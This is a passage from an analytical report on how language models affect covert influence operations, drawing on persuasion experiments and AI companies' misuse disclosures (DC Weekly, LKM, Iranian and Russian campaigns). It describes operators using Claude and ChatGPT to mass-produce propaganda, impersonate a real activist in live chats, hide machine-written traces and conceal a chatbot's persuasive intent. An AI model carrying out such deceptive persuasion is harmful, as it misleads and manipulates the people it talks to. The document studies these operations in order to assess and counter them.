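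Low participation can cancel out the advantage of conversation. If a conversation is one and a half times as persuasive as a post, it changes more minds in total only if more than two-thirds as many people complete the conversation as would read the post. Far fewer people will spend nine minutes arguing about tax policy with a stranger than will glance at a post while scrolling, and those who do argue may already have strong opinions.

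The effects also fade. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the British conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between AI and human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. An operation might renew the effect by talking to people repeatedly, but the researchers did not test that.

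None of these surveys let an opponent reply before asking people for their opinion. In an election, both sides campaign, and they may both use the same models. Reddit users could read other comments, and PeaceData's readers could read other sources online. A message that gains several points when nobody replies could gain much less when an opponent answers it competently.

Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. In the study of expert persuaders, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional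 canvassers. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Concealment may also make persuasion less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61 per cent of shoppers chose a promoted book when a chatbot was told to persuade them, but only 41 per cent did when it was also told to hide what it was doing. Neither group knew beforehand that the chatbot was promoting particular books.

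### Where better writing stops helping

There seems to be a quality threshold for a single message. Once the text is legible, on topic and on the right side of the argument, improving it further adds perhaps a point of persuasion. Models with 7 billion parameters had reached that level by 2024, and so had Iranian and Russian propagandists, despite their typos. The "sufficiently high quality" that the GPT-3 paper mentions is therefore not very high. The threshold could be higher for fake journalists who pitch to real editors, or for models trained specifically to persuade, which the study of model size didn't include.

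Skill can make more of a difference in conversation. In the study of expert persuaders, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points. The elite debaters moved it by 9.7 points after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did.

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' typical length and speed, about 50 words per reply and a minute and a half between replies. It had been writing nearly 300 words almost instantly. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. So the best models argue about as well as very good human debaters when held to human speed, and their advantage beyond that comes from how much they can say.

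A covert operation would have trouble using that advantage. An account posing as a retired nurse would look suspicious if it answered every comment within a second with 300 words of statistics. In the experiment, participants rated the AI as more human-like when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, so an operator may have to choose between seeming human and being as persuasive as possible. Even the slower version would help an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, whose staff could follow only a few arguments at a time. With it, the organisation could put the equivalent of a coached debater into every conversation at once, provided that its accounts weren't removed and people wanted to talk to them.

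## What have real operations gained from language models?

Investigators usually find an influence operation after it has started using AI, so they can't tell what its operators would have achieved without AI. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, is an exception. Its operators switched from copying articles to rewriting them with a language model in September 2023, and researchers obtained a nearly complete record of what the site published before and after the switch.

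### DC Weekly before and after

DC Weekly claimed to be based in the United States and had fictitious journalists, a professional-looking design and a constant supply of news. Its operators used it to launder false stories, publishing them on what looked like a real news site so that other people would repeat them. They planted more than a dozen, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. The site's other articles probably served mainly to make it look like a working newsroom.

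Until 20 September 2023, the operators filled the site with articles copied from a few other outlets, mainly the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They changed little except the name of the source. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. A disclaimer in one of the first new articles named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the writer.

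For *Generative propaganda*, researchers at Clemson University and the University of Zurich analysed the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the site switched to using a language model. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared it with the busier months before those to avoid exaggerating the effect.

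The rise in output is a little surprising, because copying an article takes less work than telling a model to rewrite it. DC Weekly had few writers to replace, so this isn't the saving that Musser calculated. More likely, the operators had been short of suitable articles, because only a few partisan sites published the slant they wanted in English. With a language model, they could rewrite stories from Fox News or Russian-language state media to fit that slant. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model that mention a cynical tone towards NATO and a preference for Republicans over Democrats. The operators also used AI to score articles for importance, which probably helped them choose what to rewrite.

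The researchers also report that DC Weekly covered a wider range of topics after the switch, but their main measure is weak evidence for this because it describes the mix of topics within each article, not across the site. They estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy, which is higher when an article is spread across more topics. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would score zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, which the paper calls almost a doubling.

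The researchers also used a model to score how much articles from June and October dealt with particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. War broke out between Israel and Hamas in October, but both scores still rose after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. They accept that the change may have been an unintended effect of the new method. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that AI gave the operators more to write about.

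To see whether quality had fallen, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main point. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles came from established outlets, so the survey compared the model's text with the work of experienced writers rather than with the operators' own English. The operators gained text that a search engine could not trace to another site, with no clear loss of persuasiveness.

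This evidence covers only one site and one switch. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff or their plans, and they don't know what the site cost to run. They also measured how much it published, not how many people read it. If most of the articles were background for the planted stories, publishing 2.4 times as many may not have increased the site's influence by as much. The operators seem to have been satisfied with the method, because after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared that posed as news outlets from other American cities.

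### More articles in more languages

Most of the newer evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One operation ran a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents. The operation used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them.

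PeaceData paid some of its freelancers $100 an article, and at that rate the network's articles would have cost about $890,000. That sum is not a saving, because an agency would probably not have spent so much on articles that few people read. Anthropic found little engagement from real audiences and rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale because its content had not spread beyond its own sites and accounts. The company says it acted before the network could build an audience, but most of the fake accounts dated from June and July 2025. If the ban came in December or later, the network had about five months to find readers.

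The clearest gain is perhaps the range of languages an operation can use. Anthropic also describes three Iranian state-aligned operations that worked in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English and planned to expand to 20 languages. The Internet Research Agency struggled for years with English alone. Sometimes the text has been good enough for professional editors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, Hanhijärvi (2026) reports that AI helped operators linked to China produce long anti-American articles in Spanish, which they placed in mainstream Latin American media.

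### Fewer people behind each operation

Anthropic also banned four people who were using Claude to produce material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova produced Russian articles from Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and social media posts, and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least some of which went on air.

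According to Anthropic, this work would normally have required a team of trained editorial staff. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures for what the four produced before they had Claude, and it doesn't know what share of the outlets' output came from them. The published material it could match to Claude's output ranged from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. The four also worked with outlets that already had editors and an audience, so they needed help only with the writing.

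Other operators worked alone. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented news stories in Bengali, intended for video livestreams aimed at supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. An operator in Kenya asked for political posts in batches of 50, which was the daily tweet quota at the Internet Research Agency in 2014. The same operator also used this method to advertise shops. In a third case, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, one person ran a network of about 300 social media accounts, set up a fake human rights organisation, and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the United Nations.

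Some operations still need staff even when they use AI. One of the Iranian operations used dozens of activists in several provinces to repackage material from the security services. A Russian operation in Latin America set up a fake research centre, and unwitting local employees appear to have written much of what it published (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

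### Firms, software and paperwork

LKM's network had no consistent politics. Anthropic believes the network took whichever side a client was paying for, although Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. Firms of this kind were winning large government contracts before ChatGPT existed, so AI didn't create the business. AI may have made the business easier to enter, since in two of Anthropic's cases an ordinary advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal work.

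Another firm sold the tools for running an operation. Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that promoted it as a "military-grade" system. The platform combined census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also controlled about a thousand fake X accounts and supplied a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, with rewritten articles. Claude did some of the writing and helped build the software. Programmers cost the St Petersburg agency more than writers did, so help with programming may be worth more to a small firm than help with writing.

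According to its own records, the platform generated millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and found no evidence that the company won the contract it wanted from Malaysia's communications regulator.

Operators also use language models for office work, which the GPT-3 paper's argument about scarce writers doesn't cover. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first seems to have belonged to a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments. Its staff asked ChatGPT for short comments in the voices of ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. They also used it to extract usernames, format worksheets, write code for managing accounts, and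 polish their own work reports. The second group asked for large batches of short, colloquial comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and also used ChatGPT to edit work reports.

The Iranian institutions went further and used Claude for operating manuals, ministerial planning documents, and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. An operator who supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic used it to grade the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Both cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also involve internal reporting. These uses save time, but nobody outside the organisations knows how much, and a better-written report to a superior does not make the propaganda more effective.

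### Faster and larger, but not better

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) concluded in *Cheap Tricks* that language models had mostly not improved the text that influence operations publish. They reviewed nine operations for Graphika and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality and sophistication remained low and few real people engaged with the results. They describe earlier expectations of more convincing operations as "largely overstated".

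One of their examples is Falsos Amigos, a network probably based in China that used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to spread articles from the state broadcaster CGTN. Its AI-written summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of its images still carried CGTN's logo. Another is CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. The sites ran nearly identical headlines, and the operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the articles.

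However, five of the nine cases are mainly about images, video or synthetic voices, including stiff AI newsreaders and a fake Tom Cruise. A poor deepfake is weak evidence about the quality of machine-written text. Some of the faults in the writing also seem unlikely to come from a language model. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention grammatical errors in scripts from Spamouflage, the Chinese network, but models have written grammatical English since GPT-3, so a person or an older translation program may have been responsible.

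Their finding on reach has one possible exception. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The videos attracted few comments, and many of those probably came from fake accounts, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy don't count this as real engagement. It is hard to know how many of the views were real.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, similarly judged much of the AI-generated material to be low-quality, and blamed operators who put quantity first (EEAS, 2026). It recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found that AI was used in 147 of them, up from 41 in 2024.

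### Why operators with good models publish poor text

The models write well enough for influence operations. Williams and colleagues easily got convincing election disinformation from most of the models they tested in 2024, and the French agency was using Claude. Some operators choose weaker models, perhaps because no company can see what they do with them. *Propaganda Forensics* concludes that one real campaign most likely used models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. But by 2024, even quite small open-weight models could write a single message that was almost as persuasive as one from a better model.

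Many operators have little use for better text. LKM's articles followed a template intended to raise its sites in search rankings, and DC Weekly's mostly filled space around the planted stories. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* describes a network of 176 X accounts that posted links about once a minute, day and night, before Colombia's parliamentary elections in March 2026. Some of the material supported President Petro, some attacked him, and some had nothing to do with Colombia, so good prose would have added little. Graphika thinks AI may have helped write the posting software.

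Operators also have to satisfy whoever pays them. Hanhijärvi notes that, according to leaked documents, Russian operators treat attention from Western media as a "metric of success". By that standard, a ridiculous fake that journalists write about is more successful than a convincing one that nobody notices. A contractor can also easily show a client how many posts it published, but showing that they changed anybody's mind is much harder. This gives contractors a reason to publish many posts, though it doesn't prove that any particular contractor reasoned this way.

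Some of the worst text also comes from a lack of checking rather than bad writing. Anyone who had read the DC Weekly or CopyCop articles before publication would have removed the notes the model left in them. An operator with dozens of disposable sites may reasonably decide not to pay for checking, and one who doesn't know the language well would gain little from it. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned gave their instructions in Chinese, even when they wanted colloquial English.

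A few bad mistakes can also make an operation's output look worse than it usually is. DC Weekly was a low-quality site by Graphika's standards, with a generic template and leaked instructions in its articles. But only a small number of articles contained these leaks, and American readers found a random selection of the site's articles about Ukraine as credible as those it had previously copied. Investigators look for mistakes that expose an operation, while an ordinary reader may see one article with no obvious mistakes. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's verdict is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of how the text affects readers.

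### Signs of improvement in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that operators have begun to use AI to improve quality. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X that are automated or misrepresent who runs them. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their number of posts, even though text had become cheaper to produce. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for part of each day, as a person would when asleep.

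Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, chose the accounts by their behaviour rather than by whether an AI company had banned them, so its data are a useful check on the companies' own cases. But it can only infer that AI was responsible. In 2026 only 10 per cent of the accounts' posts contained original content, so some of the additional languages may have come from posts they shared. X may also have suspended the busiest accounts, which would lower the average even if no operator changed tactics. The classifier's precision was 86 per cent, so about one in seven of the accounts it identified may not have belonged in the data.

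Graphika's later work supports the point about languages. When Tibetans in exile voted in February 2026, Spamouflage accounts published AI-generated articles attacking candidates in English and Tibetan at the same time. Graphika considers the translation fluent and thinks AI most likely made this volume of material possible. The writing is clearly better than the faulty English scripts that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy described, and translators must be much harder to find for Tibetan than for English. A Russia-linked operation also used ChatGPT to build a research institute with its own papers and index. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the institute as credible-looking in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, though its posts had little reach.

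Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's conclusion about quality is therefore becoming outdated, at least for translation and fake institutions, but their conclusion about engagement still holds. The typical account in Two Six's data received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts in all three years. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. Those accounts wrote much more of their own material, but they also had tens of thousands of followers, and some of the responses came from other fake accounts. The effect of better content can't be separated from that of a large following using these data.

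Both of the Chinese operations in OpenAI's June report attracted little engagement. Anthropic found the same for most of the content in its nine cases, and the widest real reach came through radio and television stations that already had audiences. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 forecasts, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

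### The 2023 forecasts so far

Goldstein and colleagues made seven predictions about how language models might change influence operations. The record so far supports some better than others.

| Forecast in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Individuals run operations alone in several countries, but nobody has a reliable earlier count |
| Firms for hire become more important | Firms appear in several recent cases; their share of all operations is unknown |
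| Campaigns grow | DC Weekly's output rose 2.4 times, but suspicious accounts on X posted half as much |
| Existing tactics become more efficient | Likely for translation, rewriting and office work; no operation has published its costs |
| New tactics appear, such as personal chatbots | A few cases |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | No gain over copied articles at DC Weekly; better translation in 2026 |
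| Operations become harder to discover | Less copied text, but new kinds of mistake |

The forecast that messages would become more persuasive has matched real operations least well, but it applied mainly to propagandists unfamiliar with their target's language or culture. DC Weekly was a poor test of the forecast because its operators had been copying text from fluent writers. The Tibetan articles fit it better, although nobody has measured whether they persuaded anyone.

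Personal chatbots have rarely appeared in real operations. The clearest example is an operation Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it to adopt his identity, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those people did not realise AI was involved. The operation depended on the activist's existing relationships, which an invented persona would not have had.

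Operators have also not made full use of models to avoid detection. A language model can easily word the same story in 70 different ways. Yet on 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic recognised this as a sign of coordination.

### How cases reach the public

Nobody has a random sample of influence operations. An AI company can report only the operations it caught using its models, and it chooses which of those to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That choice probably makes operators look more inventive than they usually are.

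If careless operations are easier to detect, the known cases can make operations that use language models look more careless than they are. Suppose that 100 operations use language models, half of them careless and half careful. If investigators catch 60 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones, they will find 30 careless operations and 5 careful ones. About 86 per cent of the known cases will be careless, compared with 50 per cent of all the operations. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can say how much this explains the poor text in published cases.

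Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers are especially hard for AI companies to detect. OpenAI found it ironic that both Chinese groups it described used American models to write about American AI, since a Chinese programme it had described earlier emphasised running open-weight Chinese models locally. None of Anthropic's influence cases involved its most capable models. The companies' reports may therefore miss both operators who avoid their products and those who use the best ones without getting caught.

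The low engagement in these reports also partly reflects how the companies work. They often see an operation while its operators are still preparing material, and may shut down their accounts before the campaign finds an audience. Once the material is published, the companies depend on other people's data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a single company is likely to see only part of it. The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's June report is about foreign criticism of data centres and of OpenAI itself, and the company presents the campaigns as significant despite finding no sign that they shifted public opinion.

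Government data have similar problems. EEAS warns that the incidents it records are a selective sample and do not represent all activity. The increase from 41 AI-related incidents to 147 could reflect better detection as well as wider use. The true figure may also be higher, because analysts have little reason to record a well-written synthetic comment as AI.

These reports are good evidence of what operators use language models for, but they don't reliably show uplift, the difference AI makes to what operators can do. Measuring uplift requires a record of the same operation with and without AI. The researchers had one for DC Weekly because the site's publishing software made its dated posts available for download, and they collected the posts before the BBC exposed the site.

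## If writing is cheap, what still limits an influence operation?

The French advertising agency LKM published thousands of articles in about 20 languages with Claude's help, and hardly anybody read them. In 2023, some researchers had predicted results like this. They argue that attention, trust and the means of reaching people were scarce long before language models, and that cheap writing doesn't change that. If they are right, the last of the five claims behind the GPT-3 paper's argument is false, because something other than writing limits the size of operations.

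### Supply, quality and personalisation

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) rejects three fears about generative AI: that it will produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader. The paper covers all misinformation, including what politicians spread openly, but most of its reasoning also applies to covert operations.

More misinformation matters only if people want more than they can already find, or if it is hard to produce. Simon and colleagues see no evidence of either. False stories are free to read and cheap to make, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very few of them, while a small, very active group consumes most. People in that group differ from others in traits such as strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in their access to false stories. Conspiracy theories are similarly available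 online across the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Because people's attention is limited, a new false story also has to compete with all the existing ones.

Simon and colleagues point out that producers of misinformation could already have made their work look more professional. They may not have done so because polish would have made it less accessible or less authentic. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improvement. AI can also help reliable journalists. Because reliable content is much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance in its favor.

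That last comparison is reassuring only if the reliable articles cover the same subject as the false ones. Suppose someone reads 98 reliable articles and two false ones a week, and AI makes both kinds 10 per cent more appealing. The person now reads about ten more reliable articles a week and only 0.2 more false ones. But a false story about a candidate does the same damage however many accurate articles about football the person also reads.

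Simon and colleagues argue that generative AI improves a personalised message but not the systems that deliver it to a particular person, so the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck". Later experiments support their doubts about tailored arguments, finding that tailoring adds little persuasion. However, they set aside chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, which they called entirely speculative at the time. Since then, an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group has used Claude to talk to a real activist's contacts under his name.

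They also say that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere. This limit matters because several recent operations targeted Africa, South Asia and Latin America. The claim that supply is already plentiful is also less convincing for small languages. Political falsehood is plentiful in English, but there was probably much less Chinese propaganda in fluent Tibetan before 2026.

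### Demand for falsehoods in the 2024 elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked the sceptical view against a year of elections. They examined 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had collected from campaigns around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

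This is a good reply to fears about a single spectacular fake, such as the cloned voice of President Biden that told people in New Hampshire not to vote. It is weaker when an operation wants thousands of items. An operation can easily spend a few hundred dollars on one video, but paying people to write LKM's thousands of articles would have been expensive.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small impact of these fakes to demand. People look for material that fits what they already believe, and they forgive its poor quality. A crude fake can therefore succeed with people who agree with it, but even a very good one will struggle to convince anyone else. Extra material competes for the same readers, most of whom are committed partisans who already consume plenty of it. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier called distribution "the key bottleneck" for influence operations, and they still think so.

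They think the argument applies best to close races in polarised countries, where both sides campaign equally hard and voters already have all the partisan material they want. In a country where one side can barely reach voters, there might be more unmet demand for a new source of propaganda.

### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016

The best measurement of an influence operation's audience comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that posts from Russian-sponsored accounts could have reached at least 32 million Americans in eight months.

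Within the sample, however, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. For ordinary news, the top 1 per cent of users accounted for only 24 per cent of exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed contained no Russian posts. People who identified as strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Trump.

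Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. They measured what appeared in people's feeds, which people may not have read, and they covered only Twitter, while the agency organised its Houston protests on Facebook. The sample is also too small to rule out a slight effect. If the campaign had changed one vote in a thousand, only one or two of the people surveyed would have been affected.

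The same data suggest that more writing would have done little for the agency. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that users followed. Few of the Russian accounts had found people willing to pass their posts on, and just 1 per cent of all the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the posts that appeared in people's feeds. If the other 99 per cent had posted twice as much with the same success, total exposure would have risen by only about 11 per cent.

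### Followers, stations and editors

A batch of tweets in OpenAI's February 2026 report comes close to a controlled test of how much distribution matters. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single instruction. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. The wording differed a little, and one batch is not much evidence, but better phrasing is unlikely to explain a roughly 2,600-fold difference in views.

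The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Rybar's most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Ten million unchecked posts from a small model would cost about $700, so writing would hardly affect such a budget. Nimmo, who later investigated operations for OpenAI, said in an interview reported by KQED that AI helps operators produce and translate more text but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution.

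An operator with a radio station already has a way to reach an audience. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic banned was supplying Radio Lengo Songo, in the capital, Bangui, with daily material that praised Russia and the national government and attacked France and the opposition. The operator told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation also got airtime for its material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

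Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, higher than LKM's 70 websites, because the material went out on FM radio and local news outlets picked it up. Claude made the scripts cheaper, but they reached listeners because Wagner had paid for a station five years before ChatGPT was released.

Operators without their own outlet can try to place stories in other people's. In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian campaign that used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared across about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians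 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI investigated, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

In a similar Russian-linked case, also from OpenAI's February report, articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, appeared on African news sites. The operation's most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the articles raised the operation to the low end of Category Four.

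These cases don't fit the sceptics' argument perfectly, because the sceptics treat writing and distribution as separate problems. A small publication will run a competent article from a stranger, so good writing can bring an operation readers. Nobody knows how many of the Iranian pitches editors would have rejected without ChatGPT's help, and Russia's military intelligence service was placing articles by invented journalists before these tools existed. But submitting articles to small publications is one of the few ways in which the quality of a text plausibly affects how many people see it.

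### Borrowed names and hired researchers

The International Burke Institute tried to gain credibility by claiming ties to well-known people and organisations. Its website, registered in February 2025, described it as an expert community based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles investigators checked came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong person. The institute also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it, and UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute published an angry statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

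ChatGPT played a small part. Operators in Russia used it mainly to write social media posts promoting the site and to reply to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, asking them to follow the institute. Most of the posts got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The famous names may have impressed people who visited the site, but they didn't attract many visitors.

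The Russian operators in Latin America put more effort into their front organisation, the Social Research Center, which they presented as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in the region. Its unwitting local employees did much of the research, although a language model could have produced plausible reports for almost nothing. The operators evidently thought the employees were worth paying for, perhaps because an employee can interview people and vouch for the organisation.

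They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. The operation probably earned that rating for its fakes rather than its research, so the rating doesn't show that hiring people increased its reach. OpenAI's investigators were struck by how closely both the Russian and Iranian campaigns "resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

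OpenAI found signs of a connection between the Latin American operation and Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business. Anthropic linked the operator in its Central African case to the same organisation. Two of the most far-reaching cases of 2026 may therefore come from people who were already doing this work and building contacts before they had language models.

### The work that remains

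The Internet Research Agency's wage bill doesn't show how much of its staff's time went on writing, but a Chinese campaign in OpenAI's February report gives some idea of how much other work there is. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had been asking ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government at home and abroad. One status report claimed that 300 operators were at work in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators already used AI, including Chinese open-weight models they ran themselves, for monitoring, translation and writing, but OpenAI still called the effort "resource-intensive".

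The user's reports suggest what the operators spent their effort on. They provoked a dissident into arguments, then filed thousands of complaints against his replies so that X would restrict his account, and they set up dozens of accounts that imitated his. According to the user, some operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident about his or her public statements, and officers in China put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. A model can draft the complaints and the posters, but somebody still has to find out where the relatives live and put the posters up.

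The parts of the campaign that depended on posting did badly. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, under 0.3 per cent, received over 300 shares or comments. When the team attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in October 2025, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, according to the team. The related YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts. ChatGPT had refused to help plan the attack, and the team apparently went ahead without it.

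OpenAI checked the view counts itself, but the rest of these numbers come from the user's own status reports. The user may have exaggerated the work done, but is unlikely to have exaggerated the failures. In some of the reports, the user also claimed that harassed dissidents had posted less or stopped entirely. If that is true, the campaign achieved something important with posts that the general public never saw. Harassment can work even if only its target sees it, so an operation that harasses its critics is not limited by the shortage of public attention.

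### Changing the subject instead of people's minds

Some influence operations have a more modest aim than changing beliefs or votes, the effects sceptics usually ask about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays or persuades influencers to spread them. Linvill and Warren studied 11 stories about luxuries that President Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought, from yachts to Cartier jewellery.

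They measured how much people discussed each story by tracking unusual words from it. Hardly anybody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one story appeared, so they calculated the share of posts about him that contained "Cartier" afterwards. On average, each story accounted for about 8 per cent of X posts about Zelenskyy in the following week. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate that figure, and that politicians who see the posts may conclude that voters care about the subject.

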